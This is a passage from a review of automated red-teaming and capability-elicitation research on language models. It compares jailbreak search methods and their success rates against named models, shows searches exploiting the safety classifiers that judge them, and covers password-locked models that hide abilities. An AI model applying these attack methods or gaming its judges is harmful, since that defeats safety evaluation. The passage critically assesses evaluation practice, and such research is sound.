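| Llama-3.1-8B | 36–47% | 82–90% | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3–14% | 66–91% | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29–32% | 90–94% | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 54–64% | 96–97% | 2.5 | 6.6 |

RainbowPlus also kept 6,000 to 10,500 prompts per run, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The two methods' prompts were about equally varied in wording on three of the four targets, and RainbowPlus's were slightly less varied on Gemma.

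Both methods ran for the same number of steps, but they may not have tried the same number of prompts. RainbowPlus could try up to 20,000 in 1,000 steps. If the Rainbow Teaming baseline wrote one per step, as in the basic form of the algorithm, it had about ten tries per cell, compared with at least 320 per cell in the original paper by Samvelyan and colleagues. That could explain much of the gap between Rainbow Teaming's 3% to 64% in this test and its 92% to 98% in the original paper, although the targets and the mutator also differed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from keeping several prompts.

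The scoring is another reason for doubt, because Dang and colleagues guided their search with one version of Llama Guard and measured success with a larger one, which may share some of the first one's mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues had found that a search guided by Llama Guard's score learned to exploit that classifier.

In a second test, Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with nine other attack methods on 400 harmful requests and 12 models. RainbowPlus rewrote each request ten times and had the highest average success rate, 81.1%. AutoDAN-Turbo came second with 77.2% and took about nine times as long. Almost all of the difference in success rate came from one old model, Llama 2 7B, on which RainbowPlus scored 79% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36%. Without that model, the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. On GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two commercial models, RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6% of requests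 and AutoDAN-Turbo on 20.5%. Dang and colleagues suggest that RainbowPlus may do worse on well-defended models because it has no warm-up phase to refine its attacks.

### Training a team of attackers

Rainbow Teaming evolves prompts and leaves the model that writes them unchanged. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained the writers instead. They used four copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and made each responsible for some of 11 attack styles. With 14 risk categories, the grid had 154 cells. At each step of reinforcement learning, an attacker received a risk category c and a style s and wrote a prompt x, to which the target gave an answer y. The reward was

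r(c, s, x) = E_y [p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)]

Here p(c | x, y) and p(s | x) are the probabilities, according to two judge models, that the attack has the requested risk category and style, and r(x, y) is the probability that the answer is unsafe. An attack that works but belongs in another cell therefore receives a low reward. An archive with many prompts per cell supplies examples for further training. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets the ones it already tends to produce.

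The table shows each method's coverage and its QD-score, which can be at most 154. REINFORCE trains an attacker mainly to succeed, and GFlowNets trains one to write varied prompts, each with probability proportional to its reward. In the two "fine-tuned attacker" rows, a model trained on examples of attacks writes prompts without any search.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
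| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Fine-tuned attacker | 52.2 (60%) | 51.9 (69%) | 80.0 (73%) |
| Fine-tuned attacker, told which cell to aim for | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Team of attackers | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

The team of attackers did best on every target, and its QD-score was on average about 26% higher than that of GFlowNets. The results for the search and reinforcement-learning methods are averages of five runs, and the differences between methods are much larger than the variation between runs. In an experiment on three smaller targets, adding the archive to a plain team of attackers helped, and rewarding each attacker for hitting its assigned cell helped further.

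A simpler attacker that had only learned from examples covered more of the grid than Rainbow Teaming on all three targets and had a higher QD-score on two. When the prompt named the cell to aim for, this attacker beat Rainbow Teaming on both measures on all three targets and had better coverage than GFlowNets. The comparison isn't quite fair to Rainbow Teaming, which started from raw benchmark prompts, while the attackers learned from prompts that PAIR had already improved. Wang and colleagues say that the trained methods had equal numbers of evaluations, but don't clearly say the same of Rainbow Teaming.

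Like MAP-Elites in *Manifold of Failure*, the team optimized what the final score measured, since its reward and its QD-score used the same categories and the same Llama Guard model. As a check, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attack styles, but they didn't replace the model that decided which answers were unsafe. After the relabeling, the team's score on Llama fell from 102.2 to 96.2, still well above the 71.7 for GFlowNets.

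### Species instead of a grid

Someone has to choose a grid's categories in advance. Shelar and Desell instead use speciation, which sorts prompts into groups of similar ones, called species, during the search. In their first version, ToxSearch-S, the best prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader in meaning and in the kind of answer it gets. Otherwise, the search holds it in a reserve until a similar prompt arrives. Each species keeps at most 25 prompts, and the search stops breeding from a species that has made no progress for seven generations.

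They compared this with the same evolutionary search without species, over five runs of 50 generations. The target was Llama 3.1-8B, and an outside service scored the toxicity of its answers from 0 to 1. The highest score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the median of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The search with species also covered more topics. But most scores barely differed. Only 5% of prompts scored above 0.30 with species and above 0.31 without, so the gain was confined to a few extreme prompts. Both searches ran for the same number of generations, but they may not have tried the same number of prompts.

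The follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), fixed that weakness. Each configuration had ten runs of exactly 2,000 prompts, all starting from the same 50 prompts. The researchers combined two measures of similarity with two ways of forming species. The first measure compares prompts by meaning, and the second uses a classifier to judge whether two prompts imply each other. A species can form around a leader, as before, or by chaining, in which a prompt joins a dense group if it is close to some of its members, even if it is far from the others.

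| Similarity measure | How species form | Median score of the 50 best prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No species | 0.60 | none |
| Meaning | Around a leader | 0.69 | 89 |
| Meaning | By chaining | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication | Around a leader | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication | By chaining | 0.80 | 2 |

All four versions with species scored higher than the search without them. But one of the two best had almost no separation, because a single species usually held 99.5% of the prompts assigned to any species. Keeping many groups apart therefore can't be the only reason for the high scores. Chaining may have helped because it keeps more prompts available as parents than the leader method does.

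Shelar and Desell give no margin of error for the comparison with the search without species. When similarity means closeness in meaning, they estimate a difference of 0.05 between the two ways of forming species (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22). The runs vary so much that ten per configuration may be too few to confirm even the gap between 0.60 and 0.80.

Species didn't stop the best prompts from growing more alike either, as the variety of the top 50 fell during the search in every configuration. But the range of topics among prompts scoring above 0.9 differed between two searches that an evaluator would have rated equally on scores alone. With similarity in meaning and chaining, 21 species in that band covered 20 different topics. With implication and chaining, 70 prompts outside any species covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from the same starting prompt.

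### The missing test against a higher temperature

None of these experiments compared prompt search with repeatedly sampling the target's answers to the original requests at a higher temperature, on the same budget. The random baseline in *Manifold of Failure* varied the prompts and kept the target's temperature at 0.7. The other baselines also changed the prompts or the model that wrote them. The studies therefore can't show whether quality-diversity search beats sampling at a higher temperature, which is the simplest way to get rarer answers.

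Two separate studies allow a rough comparison of changing prompts with resampling unchanged ones on Llama-3.1-8B. RainbowPlus tried at most 200 prompts per cell on average, and the best prompt in a cell succeeded in about 86% of cases. Angell and colleagues kept each request unchanged and needed 10,000 answers per request to succeed on 74% of the requests. By these figures, changing the prompts took about one-fiftieth as many answers from the target. The true ratio could be very different, because the studies used different requests and judges, and because RainbowPlus could fill a cell with any request of the right kind, while Angell and colleagues had to succeed on a particular request. Some models also need far less sampling, as Hajra and colleagues found for Llama 2 and Qwen.

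Angell and colleagues found that simply rewording a request, without any search, can make a harmful answer far more likely, so even a factor of 50 wouldn't be evidence that the archive itself helps. A fair test would give the same total compute to at least three methods: sampling the original requests at a well-chosen temperature, sampling fresh rewordings of them, and quality-diversity search. Comparing the first two would show how much changing the prompt helps, and comparing the last two would show what the archive adds.

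## Do filled archive cells stand for distinct hidden behaviours?

Even a comparison with equal resources would depend on what is counted, and most of these studies count filled archive cells. Many archives sort prompts by features such as topic or style, so two cells can hold differently worded prompts that bring out the same behaviour. A judge can also wrongly label a harmless answer as a failure.

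### One behaviour behind 100 prompts

Suppose a chat model's only fault is that it invents a source whenever a user asks for one. An evaluator searches a grid of ten topics and ten tones. A request for a source triggers the fault on every topic in every tone, so the search fills all 100 cells.

An archive based on answers would need a descriptor such as the kind of fault, for example an invented source, a wrong date or agreement with a false claim. With ten kinds of fault, all 100 prompts would compete for the same cell, so coverage would be 10%. The table compares this case with two others that look identical on the prompt grid.

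| What the 100 prompts bring out | Prompt grid | Answer grid | Effective number of faults | Chance that two random failures differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fault every time | 100 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0% |
| One fault 91 times, nine others once each | 100 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 1.6 | 17% |
| Ten faults, ten times each | 100 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 90% |

The last column gives the Gini–Simpson index. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a red-teaming system for AI agents, applies this index and an entropy measure to the consequences of confirmed failures, such as stolen credentials or destroyed data.

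A prompt grid can also count too few behaviours. Shelar and Desell point out that the same prompt can get different answers, depending on the model and the sampling settings, and that users can ask for opposite things in similar words. An archive that keeps one prompt per cell may therefore discard a second behaviour.

The usual measures of variety have similar weaknesses. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) follows earlier work in using a score that rises when prompts share fewer words. Wang and colleagues object that prompts can differ in wording, or even in meaning, without differing in attack style or kind of harm. In their grid, the risk category describes the harm in the answer but the style describes the prompt, so all 154 cells could be full with only 14 kinds of harmful answer. Munshi and colleagues call the number of cells above their harm threshold "diversity", although both of their axes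 describe the prompt.

Coverage also depends on the rules for filling cells. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), one version of MAP-Elites let a sound take every cell that was empty or held a worse sound, so the first sound filled the whole grid. When each sound could take only one cell, coverage ended at about 57%. The number of entries can also be a misleading measure of variety. In tests of *QD-Rec* (2026), a system that searches for recommendations, the archive kept growing after the first 100 or so evaluations, but the average distance in meaning between its entries hardly changed.

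Answer descriptors are harder to use than prompt descriptors. An evaluator can't ask a language model for a prompt that will produce a new kind of failure the way they can ask for a prompt in slang. The same prompt may also land in a different cell when the evaluator samples another answer to it.

### A worked case with 36 filled cells

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, sorted prompts into 216 cells by attack strategy, encoding (how the text is disguised) and length, with six categories for each. Every prompt contained the same placeholder request for help with something harmful, so the archive could map different ways of asking but not different kinds of harm.

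Mitra reports that the search filled 36 of the 216 cells "across all models". Some of these cells must share a strategy and an encoding and differ only in length, because hypothetical framing accounts for 31% of them, or about 11, and there are only six encodings. There are also 36 possible pairs of a strategy and an encoding, but if each pair filled one cell, every strategy would have a 16.7% share, and appeals to authority have only 9%. Mitra also mentions only "10+" different pairs per model.

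The wording doesn't make clear whether 36 is the number of filled cells per model or the total across all four. Two of the strategies' shares, 9% and 10%, don't correspond to a whole number of cells out of 36, which suggests 36 per model.

In either case, coverage measured which kinds of prompt the search had written. The algorithm stores any prompt that lands in an empty cell, even if the model refuses it. Mitra writes in the study's poster that empty cells mark unexplored or consistently refused combinations, but under the published algorithm a refused prompt would have filled its cell. The fitness scores reflect the models' answers, with 1 for compliance, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for a refusal. Some answers scored 0.8, which Mitra also counts as a success.

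| Model | Best fitness | Strategies with a success, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small-2 (no dedicated safety training) | 1.0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | 0 |

These scores came from a program that looked for refusal phrases. Mitra read 50 of the answers and estimated that the program had misclassified about 12%, mostly by scoring ambiguous answers as refusals. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 24%. Each search tried at most about 900 prompts, and Mitra doesn't claim that Claude would withstand a larger search.

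### Failures that share a cause

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) reports the cells a search has visited separately from those where it found a verified failure. It tests process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. A failure is an edit that turns a right answer into a wrong one and still raises the solution's score. The grid has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes.

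On a Qwen reward model, the search found failures in ten cells, and the largest failure raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a second model, from RLHFlow, it found failures in all 25 cells, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. Counting failing cells would make the RLHFlow model look much weaker than the Qwen model, although its failures were tiny.

The Qwen model's ten failing cells probably had much the same cause. The model scored a solution by averaging its step scores, so adding confident filler could raise the score. If four steps average 0.80 and an edit adds four that average 0.98, the average rises to 0.89, even if the final answer is now wrong. In a control experiment with five plainer edits, all 47 failures came from the two that added filler. When Shihab and Afrin used the lowest step score instead of the average, the search found one failure instead of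 44. On harder problems it found 19 instead of 41, but the largest failure was less than a tenth as big as the largest under averaging.

Evaluators could apply the same test to a chat model. If one small repair removes the failures in many cells, those cells probably shared a fault, even if their prompts looked very different.

### When the judge is wrong

Shihab and Afrin could check each answer against a known solution, but harmfulness is a matter of judgement, and different judges can give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests with at least one successful answer.

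| Judge | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with a scoring guide | 50% |
| Reading by one author | about 42% |

The keyword search counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the text is incoherent. The 42% is one author's informal estimate, made without fixed criteria, so it isn't a reliable measure of the true rate. It still supports the Qwen3 judge over the keyword search, because the author mostly agreed with Qwen3 about the answers it had counted as successes.

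In another of their tests, translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword search and 2.7% according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 answers from one model, and 31 just translated the request back into English. A search guided by refusal phrases could fill an archive with such answers, because a mutated prompt often keeps the feature of its parent that misled the judge. Judges can also miss successes. The classifier found none for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while Qwen3 found them in 37% of cases.

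Mitra ran into some of these problems in a follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which tested four generations of Google's Gemma models. Its grid included the category of harm, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers. The first version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The November 2026 revision counts only those that the judge also labelled harmful.

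| Model | Not refused | Not refused and harmful | Harmful, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 59.4% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 45.5% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 68.7% | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 33.9% | 12.3% | 4.6% |

The original count overstated harmful successes by a factor of 2 to 3, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for prompts evolved against one generation and tried on another. The last column comes from 400 requests tried once each, while each search made about 10,000 attempts and kept the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. The gap between the last two columns therefore includes the effect of the extra attempts, which also gave the judge more chances to err.

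Mitra had a larger Llama model check 46 answers that the first judge had labelled harmful, and it agreed on 34 (74%). The sample came from the highest-scoring attacks, so it may overrepresent answers that exploited the first judge. Across all 52 answers in the check, Cohen's kappa for harm was only 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is often low when nearly all the labels are the same, as they were here.

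### Comparing answers and checking facts

Rainbow Teaming's pairwise judging avoids a ceiling on scores and also makes a lucky verdict less likely to last. A stored score stays in the archive until something beats it, but under pairwise judging the current answer has to win a new comparison each time another answer arrives.

A comparison shows only which of two answers is worse. If both are harmless, one is still ranked worse, so the evaluator must separately check whether the final answers are unsafe. Comparisons may also still reflect a judge's irrelevant preferences. Nguyen and colleagues asked three models to rate the general quality of answers. Adding words without adding information raised the average score from two models and lowered it from the third. A search guided by a judge that favours long answers could drift towards them.

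For some behaviours, a program can check the outcome, so no harm judge is needed. It can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, run tests on code, or search a log for unauthorised payments by an agent. This doesn't work for failures such as bad advice to an anxious user, where no simple fact shows whether the model failed.

Automatic checks can fail too. Shihab and Afrin's program couldn't read the scores from a third reward model and returned zero every time. They excluded the run, but someone who looked only at the number of failures could have mistaken the result for perfect robustness.

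### Would the failure happen in use?

Few ordinary users would send the disguised text in Mitra's archives, but more would ask questions from the natural categories that Rahn and colleagues searched. Supporters of search can reply that the purpose of an audit is to find possible failures, and that an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Suppose one query in a billion is of a certain kind, and a model fails on that kind half the time. A service handling a billion queries a day would see about one failure every two days, while an attacker who knew the prompt would succeed on about half of their tries.

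The two rates matter for different decisions.

| Finding | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|
| One confirmed failure | Whether to withdraw a claim that the model never does this |
| A high failure rate when the evaluator samples the prompt again | Whether the model needs extra protection against deliberate attackers |
| Several kinds of failing answer | How broad a repair has to be and what to test afterwards |
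| A failure rate on representative queries | Which faults to fix first for ordinary users |
| No failures found | Whether to try a stronger search, but not whether the model is safe |

High coverage isn't enough to justify releasing a model. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells with a known failure severity in each cell. After the search had covered 96% of the cells and they had repaired the failures there, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. They prove that the share of repaired cells alone can't put an upper bound on the severity of the worst failure left.

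A limit requires knowing how severity varies between similar attacks. Suppose it changes by at most L for each unit of distance, every possible attack is within a distance r of a tested one, and no tested attack has a severity above ε after the repair. Then

worst remaining severity ≤ ε + L × r

For prompts in ordinary language, evaluators have no established values for L and r. An archive can list failures that need fixing, but it can't rule out a catastrophic one.

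### Checks that a study should report

The evaluator should sample new answers to each elite's stored prompt and report the new failure rates, because selecting prompts by their original scores favours lucky results. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a similar measure, the share of failures that recur in independent trials.

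Clustering the failing answers by the kind of fault shows how many behaviours the archive contains. The count depends on how similar two answers must be to share a cluster, so a study should report results for more than one cut-off. Someone should also read examples from every cluster, because answers that are close in meaning can still reach opposite conclusions.

Human reviewers should label a random sample of successes and failures without knowing which method produced them. *AgenticRed* (2026) compared its judge with human labels and found a precision of 0.91, so about nine in every 100 answers that the judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. Precision falls as real successes become rarer, so a figure from an attack that usually works doesn't carry over to a search that rarely succeeds.

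Results can differ greatly between runs of the same search. In Mitra's three runs on Gemma 4, the success rates for copyright requests were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. Three runs per model are too few to establish a difference between two models. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. Even that complete separation therefore gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With five runs per model, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

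A behaviour isn't hidden from sampling if repeating the original request would produce it in as many tries as the search used. Llama 2 gave no successful answers when it answered each of 50 unchanged requests once, but it succeeded on half of them within 100 tries, as scored by Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen3 judge. A search that makes 100 attempts per request would therefore have to succeed on more than half of these requests to do better than repeated sampling.

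## Can diversity search reveal hidden capabilities?

Capabilities are often easier to test than harmfulness, because a program can check many of the answers. Most of the evidence on hidden capabilities comes from giving models many tries at the same problems. A few researchers have instead used archives and novelty filters to look for capabilities that nobody had thought to test.

### Base models catch up after many tries

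Reinforcement learning has made models much more accurate in mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets models solve new problems or only helps them find solutions they could already reach. They compared the share of problems that models solved within k tries (pass@k) before and after training. The trained models solved more problems on a single try, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries.

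The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems from a benchmark called Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Correct on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled accuracy on a single try, but the final model solved about 43 fewer problems within 256 tries than the base model. Most of that loss came after step 150. However, three of the five other training algorithms in the study matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 tries on the same problems.

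The base model solved 23 of 30 harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. An evaluator who sampled only the trained model would have missed four problems that the base model could solve.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the gap would close if they raised the trained model's temperature until its answers had the same entropy as the base model's. With many tries, the trained model solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

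### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that a model can be right by luck if it gets enough tries. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem within 1,024 tries. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

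Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives base models too much credit. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, replaces c with the number of answers in which both the result and the reasoning are correct. Suppose a model gives 1,024 answers to a problem, and 20 have the right result but only one has sound reasoning. Its pass@256 is over 99%, while its CoT-Pass@256 is 25%.

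Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. A judge model with 8 billion parameters read each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of tries up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

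The result depends on the judge, which checked whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate. A judge that rejects short but valid solutions could penalise a base model unfairly. One that accepts flawed solutions would probably help the base model, because more of its correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and got the same overall result under three different rules for combining the judge's verdicts.

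They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct final answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. Responses with sound reasoning then earn (1 − p)(α − β) more than the average reward. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, they earn 0.64 more than average and those with unsound reasoning earn 0.16 less, so training favours sound reasoning. This explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how a model would learn to solve a problem it had never solved soundly.

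### Gains and losses in the same training run

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that a falling pass@k can conceal new abilities. Reinforcement learning often draws eight answers to each training problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, is practically 100%. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model's probability on a few solutions.

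The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

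Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems would appear to become solvable even if the model never changed. The experiment with restricted training is stronger evidence because it raised the total.

Other studies also found that the result depends on how the model is trained. In the controlled experiments of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model could produce almost no complete solutions to the hardest problems even in 1,024 tries, but after reinforcement learning it could reliably produce them within 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement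 learning only made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning left pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average, while a curriculum built around the limits of what the model could solve improved pass@256 more consistently.

Training may also give agents new abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model than those above, to search for information. After three rounds of training, the model's best result from two tries was better than the original model's best from 16. But the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up with the trained ones, so a comparison that stops at 16 can't show whether training added new abilities.

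Reinforcement learning can therefore also reveal what a model already knows. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on factual questions and found that trained models had a large lead over their base models with up to 64 tries, but the lead narrowed as the number of tries approached 256. Training had mostly made it much easier to sample facts that the base model rarely recalled. An evaluator who has both versions should test both, since each may show abilities that are rare in the other.

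### Letting one model invent tests for another

More tries at a fixed set of problems can't reveal an ability that none of the problems test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the scientist, invent tasks for another, the subject.

1. Show the scientist a selection of earlier tasks from an archive.
2. Have it write two new tasks of one kind, with instructions and a scoring program. It can revise them up to five times after seeing how the subject does.
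3. Find the five most similar tasks in the archive and ask GPT-4o whether the new ones are "interestingly new". If not, drop them.
4. Have the subject attempt the tasks five times, and count a success rate of at least 60% as a pass.
5. Store the tasks and the result in the archive.

This is a form of novelty search in which a language model helps decide what is new. With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 generations cost about $450 and produced 1,330 kinds of task, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups. The tasks ranged from legal interpretation to puzzles and music. About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end of the run.

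Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks and the automatic scoring. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts on the answers mostly agreed with the automatic ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The automatic scoring was slightly too generous overall and least reliable on the hardest tasks, where surprising abilities are most likely to be found. GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder when people judged the answers, but hardly changed under automatic scoring.

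Some of the successes in the paper are doubtful too. It highlights a logic puzzle with 17 clues that Lu and colleagues could not find online. But the variant printed in the appendix has the same 15 clues as the "zebra puzzle" that *Life International* magazine published in 1962, so GPT-4o could have seen the solution in training. In another example, GPT-4o had to identify an object's shape from three views, two of which show a triangle on top of a square or rectangle. It described the object as a plain pyramid, but gave the pyramid's height as 3 units and the whole object's height as 5.

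The number of tasks depended much more on the scientist than on the subject.

| Scientist | Subject | Kinds of task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Replacing GPT-4o with a much weaker subject barely changed the count, but changing the scientist more than doubled it. A large archive may therefore mainly show that the scientist is inventive.

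Most of the abilities the method finds were hidden only because nobody had tested for them. GPT-4o passed at least 80% of the tasks in 21 of the 25 groups, so these abilities were easy to see once the tasks existed. The method is poorly suited to finding abilities that a model shows only rarely on a given task. A model that succeeds once in five tries on average will miss the 60% threshold about 94% of the time, and the archive will not record a pass.

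Lu and colleagues did not compare the method with a sampling baseline, such as asking the scientist for 5,000 tasks without showing it the archive, so their results don't show how much the search for novelty helped. They also had trouble identifying surprising results automatically. Members of the public marked about 37% of tasks as surprising. The model's own choices often seemed wrong to the researchers, who eventually chose the examples by hand.

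### Evolving the models as well as the tasks

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach by changing the models too. The method starts with at least three models fine-tuned from the same base model, for example for mathematics, code and general use. It creates new models by combining the weights of two parent models and adding small random changes, then drops any that write gibberish.

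Each model's descriptor is a list of the tasks it passes and fails. The search scores a model by its average distance from the most similar models that perform better, so a weak model can survive if it solves different tasks from the strong ones. Meanwhile, a larger model writes new tasks and makes them harder or easier depending on how many of the evolving models pass. The search removes tasks that no model can solve. At the end, it picks a team of three or eight models that together solve as many of the invented tasks as possible.

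Dai and colleagues tested the teams on standard benchmarks and counted a question as solved if any member answered it correctly. One baseline was repeated sampling, in which a single general model answered each question three or eight times at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows how much better or worse the evolved teams did with the same number of answers.

| Model family | Three answers | Eight answers |
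|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −0.45% | −1.04% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.40% | +0.61% |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.49% | +1.54% |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.35% | +7.04% |
| Average | +2.45% | +2.04% |

Almost all of the average gain came from DeepSeek V1, an older model. For the three Qwen families, the average gains were about 0.1% and 0.4%. Evolving the teams also took computing power that repeated sampling did not need. For the Qwen families, diversity search added very little to what an evaluator could have found by sampling one model repeatedly. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether a higher temperature would have closed the remaining gap.

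Selecting for diversity in the archive of models did help the method. When Dai and colleagues removed this selection, the share of questions solved fell by 2.39% for teams of three and 0.88% for teams of eight.

Some of the evolved models answered questions that every baseline had missed, including eight attempts by the general model and one by a model with 72 billion parameters. But on one of these, a physics question, the baselines may have been able to answer and simply run out of space. The evaluation cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and most of the baseline answers were longer than that, while the evolved models had learned to answer within 512 tokens.

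Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method mostly recombines skills and that the starting models limit what it can produce. Recombination may still bring out an ability that neither parent model shows on its own. To find out whether the ability was hidden in a parent, an evaluator would have to test the parents with other prompts or a little fine-tuning.

### A test with a known answer

Researchers can use a password-locked model to tell whether a search has missed an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew that the ability was there and how good it was.

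Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the full ability and could also unlock other abilities, including some locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, also often worked but was less reliable. This suggests that fine-tuning works well when evaluators can supply good examples, which may be impossible if the hidden ability exceeds their own.

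Neither their tests nor Kane and colleagues' later tests on models with hidden triggers included novelty search or quality-diversity search. A search for the password itself would probably fail. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, and if a near miss gets the same weak answers as any other prompt, the search has no partial successes to build on. A diversity search could succeed only if some other kind of prompt also weakened the lock.

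Researchers could measure this directly by giving each method the same budget and calculating

share recovered = (score after search − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a search that reaches 30% without the password has recovered a fifth of the hidden ability. Running the same test with repeated sampling at several temperatures would show whether diversity search recovers more than sampling does.

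### An ability that shows inside a model but not in its answers

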